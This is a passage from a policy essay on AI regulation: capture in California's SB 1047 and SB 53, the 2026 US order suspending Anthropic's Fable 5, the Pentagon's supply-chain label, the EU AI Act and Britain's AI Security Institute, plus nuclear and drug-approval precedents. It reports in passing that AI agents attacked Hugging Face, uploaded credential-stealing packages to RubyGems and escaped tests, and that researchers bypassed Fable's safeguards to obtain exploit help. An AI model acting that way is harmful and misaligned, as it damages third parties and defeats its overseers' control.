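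| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
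| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although big companies would be expected to support a bill designed to protect them. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups, also opposed it. OpenAI did so even though Altman had asked for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier and SB 1047 required no licence. OpenAI said that the federal government should set such rules. The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company.

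Anthropic's part was more ambiguous. It asked for changes in July 2024, and in August lawmakers removed a proposed new agency division and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill. One reason he gave was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

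Newsom's veto of SB 1047 looks more like capture that weakens regulation, but nobody has proved it. Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if companies caused it and it is against the public interest. Companies did lobby for the veto, but Newsom may have agreed with them for his own reasons, and academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill. People who think it was a bad bill will say that the lobbying served the public.

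SB 53 followed the advice of an expert group set up by Newsom, which favoured transparency. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed and said it would formalise what leading developers already did. Several technology trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Both OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it.

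One of the experts interviewed in 2024 described the motive that best fits Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. A company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend more to catch up and it does not. SB 53 still has some value, because a developer that ignores its published safety plan now breaks the law. If the law has a fault, it is that it is too weak, rather than that it shuts out competitors. A developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not stop it from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The largest fine is also at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company with the main duties.

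### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech about why AI frightened him. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

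Clark said he found the attack perplexing. A week later Dario Amodei published a longer reply. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single national standard to differing state laws, and that harming start-ups would make no sense for the company because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main duties, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

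Amodei has the stronger argument on SB 53. The law places its main duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors but spares the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect. The exemption does not prove that Anthropic was generous, since Stigler observed that small firms often do well in politics because there are many of them. Under the oil import quotas he studied, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Anthropic also could not plausibly have caused most of the states' legislative activity on AI. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in about a year, on many subjects besides frontier safety.

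Sacks's suspicion is more reasonable as a warning about later laws. Anthropic has gained political influence since 2025. Earle (2026) reports in a New York Post article, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, that the company gave $40 million to Public First Action and that some members of Congress suspect it of using safety to freeze out competitors. The article quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Anthropic already employs many safety researchers, so a law that required extensive safety testing would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that employs few. But any effective safety rule would cost careless companies more than careful ones. A better sign of capture would be a requirement that costs Anthropic's competitors a great deal and makes nobody safer, such as a rule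 that every developer use Anthropic's own testing methods when others work as well.

Accusations of capture can also benefit those who make them. Wei and colleagues question whether some are sincere, particularly those from companies that stand to gain. An investor in start-ups has as much reason to call a safety rule a barrier as a big developer has to call it a safeguard.

### Would having no rule avoid capture?

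Dickinson (2026), a law professor, fears in *Law Proofing the Future* that companies such as Google and Facebook would shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would therefore rely on general laws about fraud, injury and contracts, and rarely pass new ones for AI. General laws do have an advantage here, because judges apply them to every industry and an AI company cannot easily rewrite them.

But deciding not to regulate is also a political decision, and companies can lobby for it. Leading the Future spent its millions partly for this purpose. Anyone who distrusts a rule because companies influenced it should be just as suspicious when the same companies persuade a legislature not to pass one.

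Critics can fairly answer that a company cannot shut out its rivals without the state's help. If no licence is required, nobody can deny one to a start-up. A rule that keeps out rivals can therefore be worse than no rule, whereas a weak rule usually cannot be much worse.

The formula for weighing a rule makes the difference clear. In the example with a starting risk of 10 percent, the rule removed 4 points of risk if it worked and added 2 if it backfired, and the expected gain was 0.8 points. Suppose companies water that rule down, so that it works only one time in ten but backfires only one time in twenty. The gain is then

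(0.1 × 4) − (0.05 × 2) = 0.3 points.

The companies have removed more than half of the benefit, but the rule is still worth having unless it delays AI by more than about five months. A rule this weak would probably not delay it much. But if the chance of backfire stays at the original 0.2, the gain disappears. The chance could stay that high if the public relaxes because it believes the government has dealt with the problem, or if a weak national law cancels stronger state ones. A critic who expects weak rules would therefore need to show that they are likely to backfire in one of these ways.

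Capture that excludes rivals has a less obvious effect on catastrophic risk. Richard Ngo noticed this gap in the arguments for regulation. Excluding rivals would raise prices and slow useful work, but fewer developers might race less, which could make a catastrophe less likely. The danger would grow if the excluded company had been the careful one, or if the remaining companies became powerful enough to weaken the rules later.

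### Are simple rules harder to capture?

Kokotajlo preferred a simple pause to detailed tests and safeguards partly because he feared regulatory capture. In the discussion under Tabarrok's post, he warned that companies could turn such tests into a "selective pause" that stopped everybody except the big developers who most needed to stop. He left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this.

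Yandle's article supports him up to a point. Simple rules give officials fewer decisions to get wrong, and are easier to monitor and enforce. An official who must judge whether each model is "safe enough" can favour a company in ways that outsiders may never detect. There is much less room for such favouritism when the official only checks whether a training run exceeded a fixed size.

Yet Yandle's own example is a simple ban, a law that closes bars on Sundays. It needs no discretion, but bootleggers still profit by ignoring it. A pause would likewise reward any developer that could train in secret. Simple rules also attract exemptions. A truck's weight limit is only a number, but Texas and Louisiana made it depend on how many railway stations the truck served. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, doctors could still prescribe whiskey. One expert told Wei and colleagues that,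 during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, companies tried to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counted as advanced and to widen an exemption for open-source models.

A cap on training would offer similar opportunities. Suppose the leading companies' best models each took 10²⁷ operations to train. If the law caps new training runs at 10²⁷, other companies can catch up but nobody can go further, so the leaders lose their advantage. If it caps them at 10²⁶ and exempts existing models, the leaders keep their advantage, because they can go on selling models that nobody else is allowed to match. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the cap covered armies or further training of old models.

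A narrower version of Kokotajlo's claim holds. Companies can capture a simple rule, but they mostly have to do it while lawmakers are writing it, and journalists and competitors can then read the exemptions in the text. With a discretionary rule, companies can try again at every decision. Simplicity gives less protection against companies that want no rule at all. A pause would impose large, obvious losses on every leading developer, so they would have a strong reason to fight it together. Kokotajlo did not expect a pause, because he thought the corporations were too powerful.

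## How well have governments handled frontier AI so far?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained why central planners go wrong even when they mean well. The facts they need are scattered among millions of people, who each know something about a particular factory, ship or customer, and much of this knowledge goes out of date before anyone could report it to the planners. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Prices partly solve it. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and everyone who uses tin uses less of it without having to know why.

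An official who is thinking of blocking an AI model faces something similar. The official needs to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, what people can already do with other models, and what users would lose. What people can do with other models changes whenever a company anywhere releases a new one. Thresholds in law go out of date too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries serious risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that more efficient training will probably soon produce models below California's line that are more capable than today's best. (LawAI is a research institute that studies AI law.)

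An AI regulator is only partly comparable to Hayek's planner. The planner had to learn what every factory needed, whereas a handful of companies hold much of the information an AI regulator needs, and a law can order them to disclose it. Prices also help less here than they do with tin, because the price of a model does not reflect harm to outsiders, such as the patients in the hospital example. Hayek also made an exception for scientific knowledge, and whether a model can break into a bank's computers is mostly a scientific question. He thought a body of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them.

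Four recent cases show what governments have done with the knowledge they had. They can't be used to estimate how often governments fail, because they are among the best-known cases, two involve the same American administration and the same company, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had acted differently. But one case is enough to refute a claim that governments never do something, and the details can show whether officials went wrong because they knew too little or for some other reason.

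### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

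Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody after a US order, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

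Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

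The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, yet the order covered people from everywhere. Fable's users also receive only its answers, not the model, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

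The department might reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which Anthropic itself has often warned about. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, but the rules do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

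A rule written for AI models might have fit better. The Biden administration had written one that would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025 and had no similar rule to use thirteen months later.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls altogether. Fable became available again the next day, after a 19-day absence. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

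### Was the order a mistake?

Anthropic says it was. The company tested other models on the same task and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could exploit the single flaw, including its own small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if governments applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new frontier model, because no developer can yet make safeguards that resist every trick. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

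The administration blamed Anthropic. An unnamed senior official says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company did not take the request for fixes seriously and lost the government's trust. Fox Business also reports that officials had told Anthropic its release would be the first test of an executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. A source close to the company denies that it refused to fix anything, and says officials first asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without explaining why.

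The two sides also disagree about what Amazon found. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities, while Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities. If the officials had good reason to believe what Fox Business reports, acting quickly made sense. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's view that the careful course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards.

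Outsiders can't tell who is right, because nearly all the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. If Anthropic is right, the order was a clear case of over-regulation. It deprived hundreds of millions of people, by the company's account, of a model for 19 days, though they could still use the company's older ones. That is a small loss compared with the one-year pauses in the earlier examples. If the officials were right, this brief interruption may have prevented serious attacks.

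Some of the harm continued after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users complained within days that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology. It adds that countries which see Washington cut off a leading model have a strong reason to build their own. If they did, more governments and companies would join the race that the order's defenders want to control.

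The knowledge problem explains less of this than it first seems to. The most important missing fact was whether Fable gave an attacker any information that other models would not, and a skilled tester can check that in days. The Commerce Department had skilled testers at CAISI, and Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If the order was a mistake, officials probably failed to use knowledge they had or could have obtained. Nobody had agreed beforehand what finding would justify a recall, so Anthropic could not have known how to avoid one, and other developers could learn little from its experience.

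The government reversed the order quickly, which counts against the premise that governments rarely repeal their mistakes. But in the administration's view, the order was never a mistake and ended because it had worked. If that is right, the reversal is not evidence against the premise.

The episode also gives some support to Tabarrok's prediction that governments will restrict civilian AI while keeping dangerous uses for themselves. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, the Financial Times had reported about a week earlier that the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service, was using Mythos for cyberattacks.

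### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk"

Four months earlier, the same administration had punished Anthropic for restricting its model too much. The government had known the relevant facts in that dispute for years.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes nearly all AI regulation, described the defence department's contract to use Claude in a conversation published by Persuasion. In 2024 the department agreed to use Claude in classified work, under terms that restricted its use for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that select and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 with essentially the same limits. That autumn Emil Michael, a senior official at the department, decided the limits were too restrictive and tried to renegotiate them.

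The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not give up the two limits. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February. When it passed, he announced on social media that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. Three days later, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine told clients in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) that neither man had cited a legal authority.

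The department made its formal decisions in early March under two laws that let it exclude suppliers who might tamper with its computer systems. Anthropic (2026) says in its court brief that a determination dated 3 March reached it on 19 March. The company challenged each decision in a different court, and the courts disagreed with each other.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
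| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two judges to one on 25 September 2026 |

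In California, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the first decision in March. She found that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August she ruled that the law did not cover Anthropic and that the government had retaliated unconstitutionally, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

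The Washington court did not think Anthropic had bad motives either, but held that the broader law does not require any. The majority wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. They also found no link between the department's decision and Anthropic's public statements on AI safety, because the department had kept doing business with the company through years of such statements and broke with it over the contract.

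This reading makes the law very broad. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could label a software company a risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, feared that the government could do the same to any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

The department had a serious interest at stake, because an army needs to know that its tools will work in a crisis, and it is odd for a private company to decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. But the department could have protected that interest by buying from another company. The judges accepted its preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, and said that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. However,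 ending one contract would not have stopped other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The size of the damage is uncertain. Anthropic's executives spoke of billions of dollars in lost business and reputation, according to CGTN (2026). In April the Washington court refused to suspend the label, although it thought the company would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). By September the court was less sympathetic, noting that the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion.

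The department did not correct itself either. Anthropic asked it on 17 April to withdraw the label (MLex, *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*). The department reviewed its decision and upheld it in early June, and Anthropic complained that it had not been told promptly (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The California court corrected half of the matter, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the other half as still in force. Anthropic asked the full Washington court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit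 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

This record supports the critics who fear what governments will do with power over AI companies. The government's actions may also have harmed safety, since a developer that sells to the government now has a reason to leave limits out of its models. But the government did all this without any law on frontier AI. The law that the Washington court applied and the statute behind the Fable order both date from 2018, and Congress wrote neither with chatbots in mind. A critic who wants to keep such powers out of officials' hands would therefore have to push for narrowing existing laws as well as oppose new AI laws.

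### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union started with a detailed law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when lawmakers were thinking of single-purpose systems, such as those that sort job applications. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added rules for general-purpose models.

Under that part, developers of general-purpose models must tell businesses that build on these models what they can and cannot do, and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most capable models must also organise attacks on their own models to find weaknesses, and protect the models from theft and hacking. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't automatically exempt its developer, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025, gives companies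 one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The largest fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

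The Commission first used its new powers within a month, when it requested information from AI developers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training material nor joined informal talks. The Commission also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release. A developer that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine, and the Commission can go on to test the model itself.

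OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had to answer questions from Brussels, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, which links the questions to incidents in which their models attacked other companies during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her officials were still reviewing the replies in October. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, and four months of enforcement is too short a time to judge whether the law prevents harm.

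The duty to report serious incidents is a better test of what lawmakers knew, because a real incident has already tested it. Lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident before the part on general-purpose models and never revised it. The definition covers deaths, serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI considers harm to property the only category that could plausibly include the attack on Hugging Face, but lawyers usually take "property" in this context to mean physical things, so a literal reading of the law would not have required a report of the best-known AI accident of the year.

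The Commission had noticed the gap. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but they don't bind companies or courts. The Act also covers only models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI reported the attack to the Commission anyway, but it did not report an incident in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI thinks the uncertain wording may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report the incident.

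The Union has also delayed part of the law. In July 2026 an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027. It moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The delay does not affect the duties on frontier models.

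Defenders of the Act can call the delay self-correction, since lawmakers saw that a deadline was unworkable and changed it before it did any damage, which critics say governments seldom do. But if the duties were worth having, the delay is also a failure to act, because people wrongly turned down for a job or a loan by a faulty system will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months. The Union had set the deadline itself, and its standards bodies missed their own deadlines.

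The same amendment shows that the EU can add a rule quickly. It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta that day about such apps on their services. Officials understood the harm well, and the ban did not require them to predict what future models will do.

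Staffing may limit regulators more than anything else. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office employed more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technical specialists, and frontier safety is only one of their tasks. With advice from a panel of 60 outside scientists, the office's staff now have to check the safety claims of companies that can pay engineers many times a European official's salary.

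### What Britain's institute knows

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can understand frontier AI. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, out of a task force set up earlier that year with £100 million. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offers technical staff salaries of up to about £145,000, much more than most civil servants earn but less than a leading AI company would pay.

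The institute's main work is testing models, often before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9 percent in late 2023 to about 50 percent. The testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but this was becoming harder. They took about ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

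These results answer two of the questions an official would have about a dangerous model: what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The institute can keep its answers up to date by repeating the tests on each new model, whereas a legislature has to amend a statute. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had made changes in response to more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute on weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic names the institute among those who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

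The institute compares well with other public bodies on cost, at about £1 a year for each person in the country. Its benefits to the public are harder to assess because of the measurement problem Wolf described.

The institute has no legal power to make developers do anything, including hand over a model, allow inspection of systems they use only internally, or delay a release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release, months after they had agreed to such testing at an international summit in Britain. Access has improved since then, but the companies still decide how much to give. Because the institute depends on their cooperation, it has some reason to avoid embarrassing them, although its published findings have not been especially favorable to them.

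Ministers can easily redirect the UK's AI Security Institute because it has no statute of its own. In February 2025 the government renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change may have been sensible, since it let staff concentrate on crime and national security, but the institute still depends on the interest of whoever is in office.

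The British record weakens the claim that governments cannot know enough about frontier AI to regulate it. It is not evidence of whether a government that knows enough will act well, because Britain has tested the models but has not decided what anyone may do with them. An institute that could block a release would attract lobbying that a purely advisory one can mostly avoid, and its staff would have to defend their judgements in court.

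### Failures to act

Critics of regulation usually count the things governments did, which leave more evidence than the laws they didn't pass. The Fable order and the supply chain label, for example, both left letters, court files and angry customers.

In Britain, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years after Labour won the election, Parliament has passed no such law, so the AI Security Institute still depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

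California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical incident, but its definitions are too narrow. LawAI finds that three of the four apply only after grave harm has occurred. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the category for catastrophic risks requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a developer can't judge with confidence. If agents escape from a test and attack another company, the incident will often fall outside all four categories. When developers do have to report an incident, a "short and plain" description is enough. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a better definition, so this mistake may be corrected.

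Congress has not given any agency a clear power to stop the release of a dangerous model, or set any limits on such a power. The order President Trump signed on 2 June arranged for companies to give the government early access to their models voluntarily. The administration had reportedly tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing Fable and Mythos, and after the release it turned to export controls. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Some of what went wrong in June therefore resulted from earlier inaction.

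Failing to act counts against a government only if it could have done better, and on reporting duties governments probably could have. California and the European Union had already imposed such duties and chosen offices to receive the reports, and a wider definition would have added little to developers' burden. It is less clear that a national licence for frontier models would have been an improvement. Congress might well have put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing, which would have given the department firmer legal authority for the Fable order but no better evidence.

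## What does the regulation of other hazardous technologies show?

Governments have had rules for frontier AI for only a year or two, and much of the evidence about those rules comes from the parties to a dispute. The regulation of reactors, medicines and airliners has a much longer record. Critics of AI regulation tend to cite nuclear power and drug approval, while supporters tend to cite aviation. Both sides can cite the American response to Covid-19, because the same government failed badly at testing and then succeeded with vaccines within a year.

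### Nuclear power and the coal that replaced it

Most products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, but American nuclear plants got more expensive. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the construction costs of 107 of these plants and found that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a design did not help, since the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four standard designs they examined.

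They then split the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that studies innovation, cites this figure to argue that growing regulation made plants harder to build. But the figure doesn't show why indirect costs rose. The government database behind it lists several possible causes, including a flood of new safety rules, companies' reactions to them, designs that kept changing and low morale. Most of these stem at least partly from regulation.

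For a more precise answer, the researchers studied the containment building, the airtight structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute about 30 percent of the increase directly to safety compliance, meaning inspections and quality checks that interrupted the work. This figure is only a rough guide to the whole plant, since the building's direct costs were 3 to 4 percent of the total. It may also be too low, because the researchers count a thicker steel shell as research and development, although safety was one of its aims. The shell, five times as thick as before, was the largest single addition after 1987 and came with a new Westinghouse design that relied less on human operators in an emergency.

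Bad management contributed too. Construction workers at American nuclear plants were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools and materials, or because crews got in each other's way. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, concedes that the effects of the rules are hard to separate from those of management and design. It says the worst cases were plants that builders had to rework halfway through because the standards had changed. It also says that some rules had good reasons, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost.

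Japan and France also regulate reactors, but costs were stable in Japan from 1980 to 2011, and in France they fell when the same firm built several plants of one model. So nuclear regulation doesn't always lead to the cost increase seen in the United States.

American utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors. Many of these didn't need to be replaced, because demand for electricity had grown more slowly than forecast. But the country more than doubled the electricity it made from coal between 1970 and 1990. The Zimmer plant in Ohio was almost complete as a nuclear plant in 1984 when its owners gave up after years of trouble over construction quality and decided to convert it to burn coal.

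Coal was a deadly substitute for nuclear power. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, compared with less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause about 170 extra deaths a year. If safety rules stopped ten reactors and coal plants ran in their place for 30 years, the rules would have caused about 51,000 deaths. By comparison, United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl would eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to it.

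My ten reactors are only an illustration, and the rules may have prevented an American Chernobyl.

Even so, regulation plausibly backfired on a large scale here, partly because of how the government divided up the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible for the safety of reactors but not for the smoke from whatever utilities built instead.

### Drug approval after thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept it off the American market under a 1938 law that required companies to show that a drug was safe. Congress nevertheless responded with a stricter law in 1962. The new law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over tests on people, and ended automatic approval when the agency missed a deadline.

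The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the result. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, reports that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he used the equation

n = a + bX + cP − kN

where n is the number of new compounds in a year, X reflects recent sales of prescriptions, P reflects recent spending on doctors, and N is the number of compounds already introduced. The other letters are constants that he fitted to the 15 years up to 1962. The equation predicted about 41 new compounds a year for the years after the law. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman blamed the law for the entire gap.

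Peltzman found that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs had been ineffective even before 1962, so that year's drug law had little waste to prevent. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article by the political scientist Seidman, gives Peltzman's figures as savings of about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, against losses of $300 million to $400 million from fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net effect to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

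The gap of 25 is the weak point. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that Peltzman's equation did not account for how hard it was to discover drugs. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide might also have made companies and doctors more cautious, regardless of what Congress did.

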